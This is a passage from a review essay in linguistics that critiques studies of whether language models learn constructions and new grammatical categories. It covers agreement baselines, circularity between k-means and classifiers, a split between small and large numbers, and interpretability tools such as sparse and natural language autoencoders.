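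Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, therefore used sentences with an obvious scale, such as "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one". They compared two possible next sentences, "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" and the same sentence with "harder". A model might prefer "easier" simply because it is true of rocks, so they repeated the comparison with "or" in place of "let alone". For each version they calculated

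Δ = −ln p(the "harder" sentence) + ln p(the "easier" sentence)

An item counts as correct if Δ is larger with "let alone" than with "or". For example, "easier" might be four times as likely as "harder" after "let alone" and three times as likely after "or". Δ is then ln 4 = 1.39 with "let alone" and ln 3 = 1.10 with "or", so the item is correct. This comparison isolates the contribution of "let alone", but a tiny shift counts as much as a large one.

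Researchers tested 36 models on "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". Even very small models did well on the form of these constructions, but with one exception, models with fewer than about 400 million parameters scored around chance or below on their meaning. A few models with as few as 400 million parameters exceeded 90% on meaning. All the models trained on about as much text as a child encounters failed on meaning. During the training of Pythia-12b, accuracy on form peaked long before accuracy on meaning.

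The most convincing items set the construction against common sense. "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one" implies the absurd claim that tiny rocks are harder to lift. Pythia-12b still gave the absurd next sentence a higher probability after "let alone" than after "or", so it wasn't just using what it had learned about rocks. The smaller models tracked during training depended more on plausibility. The study covers only four scales and four closely related constructions, but it suggests that the negative results from 2022 were partly due to the tests and models of the time.

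Some constructions have the same form, and only the words show which one is meant. "I brushed my hair smooth" means that the brushing made the hair smooth, but in "A famous emperor buried scholars alive", the scholars were already alive when he buried them. *Beyond Memorization* (Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on both types with questions about what follows from a sentence.

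| | Common constructions with unusual words | Lookalikes with another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| People | 0.90 | 0.83 |

These models date from 2024, so the figures don't show how current ones would do. The first column alone is poor evidence of understanding, because a model that applied the most common meaning to every sentence of the same shape would do well there and badly in the second column.

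### Constructions with invented names

All the tests so far could show only whether a model has learned a construction on the linguist's list. Dunn and Eida object that such tests can't reveal constructions a model has learned in error. As a hypothetical example, if people knew 10,000 constructions, a model that had learned 9,000 of them would look impressive, but less so if it had also learned 20,000 that don't exist.

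To look for such errors, they took 500 English sentences from UD treebanks, 100 for each of five clause types:

- Intransitive: "One little boy stands up."
- Transitive with a noun phrase as object: "They just built a hotel in Syria."
- Transitive with a clause as object: "Quinn realized that he should be going."
- Passive: "Tropical cyclones are sustained by a form of energy called latent heat."
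- Double object: "I faxed you the promotional on the Nimitz post office."

The researchers judged the 100 sentences of each type to be examples of one construction. Any further division by a model would then be a false positive.

For the first experiment, Dunn and Eida invented five construction names, including "the Pristine Exemplar construction" and "the Reverted Focus construction". In each prompt, they gave GPT-4 one of these names, an example sentence and six more sentences of the same clause type, and asked it to pick the three that belonged to the named construction. They ran 100 prompts for each combination of name and clause type, each with a different example sentence.

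Dunn and Eida then checked whether GPT-4 consistently grouped the same sentences together. A pair of sentences had 100% agreement if GPT-4 grouped them together in all four prompts where both appeared, and 66% if it grouped them together twice and separated them once. Average agreement for the 25 combinations ranged from 90.3% to 94.5%. They conclude that GPT-4 reliably distinguishes constructions that people don't have.

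### What random sorting would score

The problem is that two given sentences rarely appear in the same prompt. Each prompt contains six sentences, which form 15 pairs, so 100 prompts contain 1,500 pairs. But 100 sentences form 4,950 possible pairs. If the sentences are chosen at random, a given pair appears together only 1,500 / 4,950 ≈ 0.30 times on average. Most pairs never appear together, and most of the others do so only once.

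A pair of sentences that appears together only once gets 100% agreement by the rule above, because there is no second result to compare. To see how this affects the average, suppose GPT-4 picked three of the six sentences at random every time. Two sentences would then be on the same side with probability 2/5 and on different sides with probability 3/5. If a pair appears together twice, the two outcomes match with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, which gives 100% agreement. If they differ, agreement is 50%. The expected agreement for such a pair is therefore 0.52 × 100% + 0.48 × 50% = 76%.

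| Times the pair meets | Expected number of pairs | Agreement if sorting is random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,654 | none to measure |
| 1 | 1,111 | 100% |
| 2 | 167 | 76% |
| 3 or more | 18 | about 76% |

Random sorting would score an average of 96.6% across all pairs that occur together, or 93.8% if pairs are weighted by how often they do. Dunn and Eida's 25 results average 93.0%. GPT-4 could have got the published scores by always picking the first three sentences from a randomly ordered list.

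If the researchers left out pairs that appeared together only once, random sorting would score only 76%, and 93% would be good evidence that GPT-4 sorted the sentences in some consistent way. The main result depends on this choice, which the paper doesn't explain. Reporting agreement only for pairs that appeared together several times would settle this. A simpler design would use 12 sentences instead of 100, so that every pair appeared together about 23 times in 100 prompts.

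The scores also can't support the claim that the invented names made no difference, because each score measures agreement among prompts with the same name. Two names could lead GPT-4 to sort the sentences in opposite ways and still both score 93%. The scores also can't show that the example sentences made no difference. With so few repeated pairs, GPT-4 could reasonably choose the three sentences most similar to the example every time, and the score would still be high.

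The prompt to GPT-4 also stated that three sentences belonged to the construction. GPT-4 answered only a handful of times that none did. Its choices therefore don't show that it would have divided the sentences without being told to.

Dunn and Eida next looked for larger groups. They counted how often each pair of sentences appeared together in GPT-4's answers, then used k-means, a clustering method, to divide each set of 100 sentences into two groups. They report that between 71.1% and 80.5% of the sorting fitted these groups. This figure also has to be compared with chance. If k-means put 85 sentences in one group and 15 in the other, 74% of randomly chosen pairs would fall within a group. The paper doesn't give the group sizes. The researchers also formed the groups from the same answers they used to evaluate them, which raises the figure further.

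### Splitting embeddings in two

The second experiment used the activations of Pythia-1.4b, averaged over each sentence and over the last two layers. Dunn and Eida also made a "grammar-focused" version by subtracting the activations for the same words in random order, which should remove most information about vocabulary and topic. They used k-means to split the 100 sentences of each type into two groups, then trained a linear classifier to predict each sentence's group and tested it on held-out sentences. For comparison, they trained classifiers to distinguish the five real clause types. The table gives the F-scores, with the grammar-focused version second.

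| Clause type | Against the other real types | One k-means group against the other |
|---|---|---|
| Intransitive | 0.92, 0.85 | 0.99, 0.99 |
| Transitive, noun phrase | 0.88, 0.79 | 0.94, 0.93 |
| Transitive, clause | 0.92, 0.87 | 0.96, 0.99 |
| Passive | 0.91, 0.85 | none, 0.99 |
| Double object | 0.93, 0.85 | 0.97, 0.97 |

The invented divisions scored higher than the real ones. This is much less surprising once one looks at how k-means works. It places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats this until nothing changes. A point x therefore belongs to the first group if

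‖x − c₁‖² < ‖x − c₂‖²

where c₁ and c₂ are the centres. Multiplying this out gives

2(c₁ − c₂)·x > ‖c₁‖² − ‖c₂‖²

This equation describes a straight boundary, the only kind a linear classifier can learn. The classifier is trained to recover a boundary that k-means has already produced.

A classifier can score highly on k-means clusters even when the data contain no real groups. For example, k-means splits the evenly spaced whole numbers from 1 to 100 into 1–50 and 51–100, with centres at 25.5 and 75.5 and a boundary at 50.5. We can test a classifier on these clusters in five rounds, holding out every fifth number in each round so that each number is held out once. In each round, the classifier places a new boundary halfway between the averages of the remaining numbers in each group. Only 50 and 51 can fall on the new boundary, so the classifier makes at most two mistakes in 100 and scores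 at least 0.98. But 50 and 51 are no further apart than any other neighbouring numbers, and only the k-means boundary separates the two halves.

Real activations have many more dimensions, which makes the result less automatic. A straight boundary still separates the two groups perfectly, but it may not work on held-out sentences. Pythia-1.4b has 2,048 numbers per token. If all of them varied equally and independently, k-means would split 100 sentences almost arbitrarily, and a classifier trained on 80 of them would do little better than chance on the other 20. The high scores therefore show that the sentences vary much more in some directions than in others in Pythia's activations, which is a well-known property of such models. Li and colleagues cite work showing that a few dimensions dominate the distances between activations, and had to check that this didn't explain their own results.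 One such direction is enough to reproduce the example with the numbers from 1 to 100.

The groups could reflect almost anything that varies between sentences, though Dunn and Eida report that sentence length alone doesn't explain them. A fairer baseline would be artificial data with the same averages and correlations as Pythia's activations but no groups. If k-means and the classifier also scored 0.93 to 0.99 on those data, the published scores would not be evidence of separate groups.

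Group sizes also matter. If 95 sentences were in one group and five in the other, a classifier that always chose the larger group would have an F-score of 0.97 on that group. The missing result for passives suggests that some splits were very uneven. The paper explains that k-means "forms a single group" for passives, although it normally returns two groups when asked for two. Perhaps the second group contained only one or two unusual sentences, too few to train a classifier.

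### A biased method or extra constructions?

Dunn and Eida could reply that they meant the experiment to demonstrate this circularity. They call the invented constructions "puppet" hypotheses and say the experiments simulate what would happen if a linguist proposed a false analysis. On this view, if a meaningless split passes the usual test with an F-score of 0.99, passing the test can't show that a construction exists.

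This warning is right about any study that finds groups in a model's activations and then takes a good classifier score as confirmation that the groups are real. It applies less well to most of the earlier work that Dunn and Eida criticise, where the labels came from linguists. Such studies can give negative results, and several did. The smallest model in the sorting experiment grouped sentences by verb, and the models trained on child-sized text failed on the meaning of "let alone". If someone divided the 100 passives by tossing a coin, a classifier would be right about half the time on held-out sentences. Dunn and Eida's statement that one "could have confirmed any constructional analysis in this way" is therefore too broad.

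A false distinction can look well supported even if a linguist proposes it before testing the model. For example, a linguist might propose that passives with pronoun subjects are a separate construction from passives with noun subjects. The two sets would probably be easy to separate because activations contain information about pronouns. Testing whether the sets also differ in meaning or other behavior would guard against this mistake better than a higher score would.

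The paper's title also claims that models have learned constructions that people don't know, and Dunn and Eida write of a "potentially vast store of incorrect constructional representations". The warning about method undermines this claim. If the test would have confirmed a meaningless split, its result gives no reason to think that Pythia treats the two halves as different constructions. Nobody changed the activations to see whether the division affected Pythia's predictions, or tested whether the halves differed in meaning. The two experiments also used different models, and the paper doesn't compare the groups they produced. If GPT-4 and Pythia had divided the same passives in the same way, that would be evidence that the division reflected something in the sentences themselves.

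Dunn and Eida suggest that the extra constructions are too specific because large models retain details that people forget. Their evidence is one of GPT-4's rare refusals, in which it described the example sentence as having "a possessive pronoun subject (like *theirs*)" after a verb of thinking. But a single answer may not reflect how GPT-4 sorted the other sentences.

### Introspection as the final judge

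To decide whether the new groups were errors or discoveries, Dunn and Eida read sentences from both and found no grammatical difference. They print pairs of sentences with the same verb. For example, one group contains "In March 1613 he bought a gatehouse in the former Blackfriars priory" and the other contains "He bought a postcard of brilliant blue sea and dazzling white ruins." These pairs show that the verb doesn't determine the group, but the groups could still differ in proportions, such as one having many more pronoun subjects than the other.

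Some of the examples differ in ways that grammars describe. "Nor did she realize that he wrote popular literature" has its auxiliary before the subject, unlike its partner "I realize that some were not signed by the artist". The double object sentences include "I faxed you the promotional", which describes a transfer, but also "I give his case some thought", which doesn't, since "give some thought" means little more than "think". Linguists call the second type a light verb construction. The sets were therefore less uniform than the experiment requires, though this doesn't show that the model's groups follow either distinction. A group that did follow one would match a known category and so wouldn't be a hallucination.

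Introspection is also poor at detecting categories that speakers use without noticing, which would be the most interesting ones to find. English speakers used the prefix "un-" correctly long before Whorf noticed what the verbs that take it have in common, and two linguists reading a list of sentences could easily have missed it. Dunn and Eida criticise earlier studies for being unable to discover anything linguists didn't already expect. Their own last step has the same weakness, because they would mistake a real but undescribed construction for a model's error. They do allow that some of the groups might be constructions from other dialects, which their introspection wouldn't cover.

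## How to tell a new category from a known one without a label

When a feature matches no label, reading its examples can't settle whether the group they form is an error or a discovery, so the feature needs several checks. The easiest checks should come first, since they will expose most false discoveries before anyone recruits speakers for an experiment.

| Question | What a bad result suggests | What a good result leaves open |
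|---|---|---|
| Does the regularity reappear with another random seed, dictionary and model? | An accident of training | A bias that all the runs share |
| Does it remain when word identity, spelling, position, frequency and register stay constant? | A surface property | A surface property that nobody thought of |
| Is it absent from other annotation schemes, reference grammars, lists of constructions and the typological literature? | An unlabelled known category | A description under a name that the search missed |
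| Does it predict new facts about speakers' judgements, corpora or invented words? | At most a fact about the model | Another category that makes the same predictions |
| Does the model's output change when researchers alter it? | A feature the model doesn't use, or one with a backup | Whether speakers have the category |

### What each check involves

Dictionaries for the same model can differ in their individual latents, so researchers should compare the tokens that whole groups of latents activate on. A harder test is whether the category reappears in a different model with a different tokenizer, but trivial regularities can also reappear, such as the class of "that" and its misspelling "theat".

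Checking for surface cues can also wrongly rule out grammatical features, because languages express grammar partly through those cues. English subjects usually come before the verb, so in most sentences a feature for subjects looks like a feature for position. Sentences such as "here comes the bus", where the subject follows the verb, can distinguish the two.

A search of the literature should start from the words and positions that activate the feature, since its name is unknown. The negation group on the mBERT map would look new to someone who checked only UD's relations, but UD's word properties include negation. Trying to predict the feature's activity from existing labels also helps. If "plural noun in a relative clause" predicts it almost perfectly, the feature combines two known categories. What counts as known depends partly on theory. Haspelmath holds that each language has its own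 categories, so a similar class in Russian wouldn't make an English class already known.

Whorf's forecast of how people would treat his invented verb "flimmick" is still a good example of how to test a category with new predictions. Peng, Movva and colleagues point out in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) that once researchers have a description of a concept, they can mark texts for it directly and no longer need the activations. The test is then independent of the model, and gaps in a latent's coverage don't affect it. But researchers have to fix the description before they see the new data, and it should predict those data better than the known categories do.

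Intervening on the model comes last because it tests whether the model uses a feature, not whether the feature is a real category of English. A model could use a shortcut that no speaker has, or represent a real category without using it.

### Small and large numbers in ELMo and BERT

The split Michael and colleagues found between small and large numbers is a good example for trying all five checks. Their annotated texts distinguish cardinal numbers ("three") from ordinals ("third"), but in both ELMo and BERT-large, the probe grouped small cardinals with the ordinals and put larger cardinals elsewhere. The boundary was at roughly seven, which the paper puts on the small side in one place and on the large side in another. Its conclusion lists the split among "ontological distinctions beyond traditional gold categories".

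The main patterns held in all five runs, though those runs retrained only the probe, not the models. The patterns are still unlikely to be due to chance, because they appeared in both ELMo and BERT, which have different designs and learned from different text. However, both probes used the same annotated texts, so any peculiarity of those texts could affect both.

**Surface cues.** The probe on BERT's fixed word vectors produced classes with almost no relation to the annotators' labels. A class of large cardinals would have shown such a relation, so the split probably depends on the later layers. But this kind of probe easily misses things, and the paper doesn't report looking for the split in the fixed vectors. Michael and colleagues also didn't control for whether numbers were written in words or digits. They identified the split on a two-dimensional map and didn't give its precision or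 recall.

**Existing descriptions.** There are at least three, from style guides, psychology and typology.

Many newspapers spell out one to nine and use digits from 10 up. They often treat ordinals the same way ("third", but "12th"), which would explain why small cardinals and common ordinals are grouped together. This convention would put the boundary between nine and ten rather than at seven, but "roughly seven" is a loose estimate from a map.

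The split could also reflect a sense of quantity. George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) describes an experiment in which people recognised groups of up to five or six dots almost without error but had to estimate larger ones. Later research puts the limit nearer four. A text model has no visual experience of dots, but it could learn quantity from text that mentions families with three children and stadiums with 40,000 seats. In that case, we would expect a gradual change with size instead of a sharp boundary.

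The typological explanation comes from Greville Corbett's *Universals in the Syntax of Cardinal Numerals* (1978). He found that where simple numerals in a language differ in behaviour, the lower ones are more like adjectives and the higher ones more like nouns. Russian shows the whole range:

| Russian numeral | Match with the noun's gender | Noun after it, when the phrase is a subject |
|---|---|---|
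| odin (one) | Full, like an adjective | Nominative |
| dva (two) | Partial: "dve" before feminine nouns | Genitive singular |
| pjat' (five) | None | Genitive plural |
| million (million) | None, and it has a gender and plural of its own | Genitive plural |

Corbett's finding is the most interesting candidate because it is a grammatical split between small and large numbers, but it fits the English result badly. "Three" and "forty" behave alike in English, and numerals only start to behave like nouns at a hundred, as in "a hundred dogs" and "hundreds of dogs". Corbett's finding therefore predicts a boundary at a hundred, not at seven.

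Frequency is another possibility. Stanislas Dehaene and Jacques Mehler showed in 1992 that in several languages, number words become rarer as the numbers get larger, except for round numbers such as ten and twenty.

Researchers could separate these explanations by putting different numbers into the same sentences ("the farmer sold ___ dogs"), writing each number in both words and digits, and checking which classes the trained probes assign. All the numbers should be single tokens in BERT's vocabulary, so that the number of tokens can't explain the result.

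| Explanation | Expected grouping |
|---|---|
| Spelling | "three" with "forty", and "3" with "40" |
| Quantity | "three" with "3", and "forty" with "40" |
| Corbett's scale | All four together, apart from "hundred" and "million" |
| Frequency | "twenty" closer to "three" than "seventeen" is |

Russian would be a fairer test of Corbett's explanation, because its grammar separates four from five in a way that neither spelling nor quantity predicts. The test should hide the noun or use a model that reads only from left to right, since the noun's ending would otherwise reveal the answer.

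Researchers could test whether the model uses a direction by shifting activations along it. In Russian, they could shift the activation for "five" towards "four" along the direction that separates them. If the direction is grammatical, the model should predict a genitive singular noun. In English, they could shift the activation for "forty" towards "three" in "between forty and" and see whether the next number it predicts becomes smaller or merely changes from digits to words.

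Until someone runs these experiments, spelling seems the most likely explanation. It accounts for both the ordinals and the cardinals, and it doesn't require the model to represent quantity. In that case, the split would be neither new nor grammatical, even though the annotators' labels don't include it.

### Finding candidates

The number split turned up by accident. Peng, Movva and colleagues think sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can make such discoveries more systematic. In the large evaluations where SAEs did worse than simpler methods, researchers chose the concept in advance, for example by asking whether a name belonged to a basketball player. In the successes Peng, Movva and colleagues cite, researchers started with an outcome and searched for whatever predicted it. In one study, they trained an SAE on news headlines, picked the latents that best predicted clicks, and had a language model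 describe them. Another study found that a larger model was better than a smaller one from the same family at archaic spellings, such as "wood" for "would".

An "unknown" concept in their sense is one that the researcher couldn't have specified beforehand. They note in a footnote that the concept may be familiar, and give the example of surprise as a predictor of clicks. Finding a known category without a label would therefore count as a success for them, but not as a discovery for a linguist.

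Linguists could adapt the method by first accounting for the factors they already know. English speakers choose between "gave her the book" and "gave the book to her", and in 2007 Joan Bresnan and colleagues predicted more than 90% of such choices from factors like the length of each phrase and whether it was a pronoun. Linguists searching for new categories would look only for latents that predict the choices these factors miss. Peng, Movva and colleagues cite economics research that measures the gap between the best possible prediction and the prediction from known factors. If the gap is small, a new category has little left to explain.

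### New words for a model's concepts

Once researchers have a candidate category, they need to name it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for new words, on the premise that people and models divide up the world differently. They suggest calling a unit that responds to positive and negative reviews "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. Typologists already capitalize "Dative" in "the Russian Dative" for a similar reason.

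Their best evidence that people can learn unfamiliar concepts is a 2023 study they cite, in which researchers extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. They argue that a long description in ordinary words would not be an adequate substitute for a new word because it would be too cumbersome to reuse, just as nobody could form "houseboat" without the word "house".

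Giving a grammatical category a new name helps keep readers from overlooking how it differs from known ones, but it also makes the similarities harder to notice. If Chi and colleagues had invented a name for the negation group, readers would have had more trouble connecting it with the old relation neg.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and trained only that word's embedding on examples of a concept, such as one-sentence answers. They then asked the model what the word meant and replaced the word in the prompt with the model's description. Averaged over seven concepts, the new words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples, and the long descriptions closed 83%.

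Gemma suggested "lack" as one synonym for the single-sentence word. The synonym makes no sense to a person, but asking for "a lack answer" cut the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also shortened answers from Gemini, a different Google model. So a description can work on models without explaining anything to people. If researchers used this method to describe an unfamiliar grammatical feature, they would also have to check that people could use the description to pick out new examples. The method can't find a category on its own because it needs examples of the concept before it can name it.

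### Are automatic descriptions biased?

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) skip the list of latents and describe an activation in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them for several of Anthropic's Claude models. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a few short passages about it. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and tries to recover the activation. The score is

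1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The trained NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8, so they failed to recover 20% to 40% of the variation, which could easily include an unfamiliar grammatical distinction.

The score does not favour English, and when the researchers left out an initial stage of training, some runs produced garbled text while the score rose. That stage used summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of what a model might be tracking in a text. The prompt for these summaries suggested kinds of features to mention, including unclosed brackets and the noun phrases that tend to follow verbs in "-ing". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. A penalty then kept the verbalizer close to what it had learned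 at this stage. These two steps make the descriptions readable, but they also tie them to grammatical ideas Claude already had.

The verbalizer may also describe the text instead of the activation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this text inversion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that it happens only in part, because the descriptions are too short to reproduce long contexts. Partial inversion may still be enough to cause this problem for grammar, since a verbalizer that recovers the last few words can analyse them as a textbook would, whatever categories the original model used. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) raises a related problem, that a verbalizer built from the same base model shares that model's prior assumptions.

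Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the score shows only that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, not that it correctly says what the activation does. In the number split, the description "a small number such as three" might let the reconstructor recover the activation very well whether the model is representing quantity, spelling or an adjective-like numeral. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues check some descriptions by editing them and steering the model with the difference. This changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" about half the time. The same check would be useful here only if the edit changed just one property of the number.

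Descriptions of SAE latents have a similar problem. In *Semantic Regexes* (2025), Boggust, Ren and colleagues replaced free English with a small formal language. It can refer to an exact string, the forms of one word or a field of meaning such as colours, and can combine these or restrict them to a context. This sometimes improves a description. One latent had been described in free English as responding to "54" in years, times and other references, and the formal version was just the string "54". But the language has no basic term for a part of speech or a grammatical relation, so "subject of a relative clause" would have to be expressed as a field or a context.

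These descriptions were nonetheless about as accurate as free-form English ones on Boggust and colleagues' tests. Perhaps most latents do respond to words and topics. The tests, in which GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged the descriptions, may also fail to detect missing grammatical detail.

Some bias towards familiar categories therefore seems very likely, but its size for grammar is unknown. Whorf described the meaning of his un- verbs in ordinary words, so a lack of vocabulary is not the main obstacle. A direct test would add an artificial rule to a model's training text, such as a particle that appears only after nouns for hollow objects, a class that no existing grammar could have described. If the model learned this class as well as it learned plurals, but automatic descriptions identified the plurals and missed the hollow objects, the bias would be clear.

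### Can a model be evidence about human grammar?

If a category passes every check except the one that involves speakers, whether it is evidence about human grammar depends on a wider dispute over what language models can contribute to linguistics. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argued in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025) that models can inform questions about linguistic structure, processing and learning, but don't replace linguistic theory.

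Noam Chomsky has argued that models learn impossible languages as easily as possible ones. If so, a model's learning a category would be no evidence that people could learn it. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested Chomsky's claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training small models on altered English, including text with shuffled words and text with rules that depend on counting words. The models learned ordinary English better. Tim Hunter replied in 2025 that the experiment doesn't compare impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases, which is the contrast at issue. Kallini and colleagues themselves say that models learn by processes "fundamentally different from those employed by humans".

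Others object that models handle only the form of language and have no understanding or intention to communicate. This objection matters less for word classes than for meaning, because linguists also identify word classes largely by form. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) supports Futrell and Mahowald and criticises sceptics who expect models to conform to generative grammar, the tradition Chomsky founded. He calls it self-serving to judge a model of language by its fit with one theory. Likewise, a new category's absence from one theory is not enough reason to reject it.

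In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to the commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reject the assumptions that models can't be linguistically competent because they learn statistics from strings of words, and that research on models in 2026 shows the limit of what models can ever contribute. Both objections are reasonable, but they defend the field rather than any particular finding. A model can be competent in English and still have some categories that no speaker shares.

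Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, distinguishes two attitudes toward how language models represent language, although his subject is meaning rather than grammar. The bold attitude is that the models' success is good reason to think their way of representing language is broadly right. The modest attitude is that it is worth studying but may turn out to be wrong. The modest attitude is enough to justify searching models for new grammatical categories, because linguists can test a candidate category with speakers, just as they would test a hunch of their own.

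The split between numbers written as words ("three") and as digits ("12") is a problem for the bold attitude. The distinction helps predict written English, so we would expect a successful model to learn it. But it can't belong to the grammar of spoken English, which has no digits.
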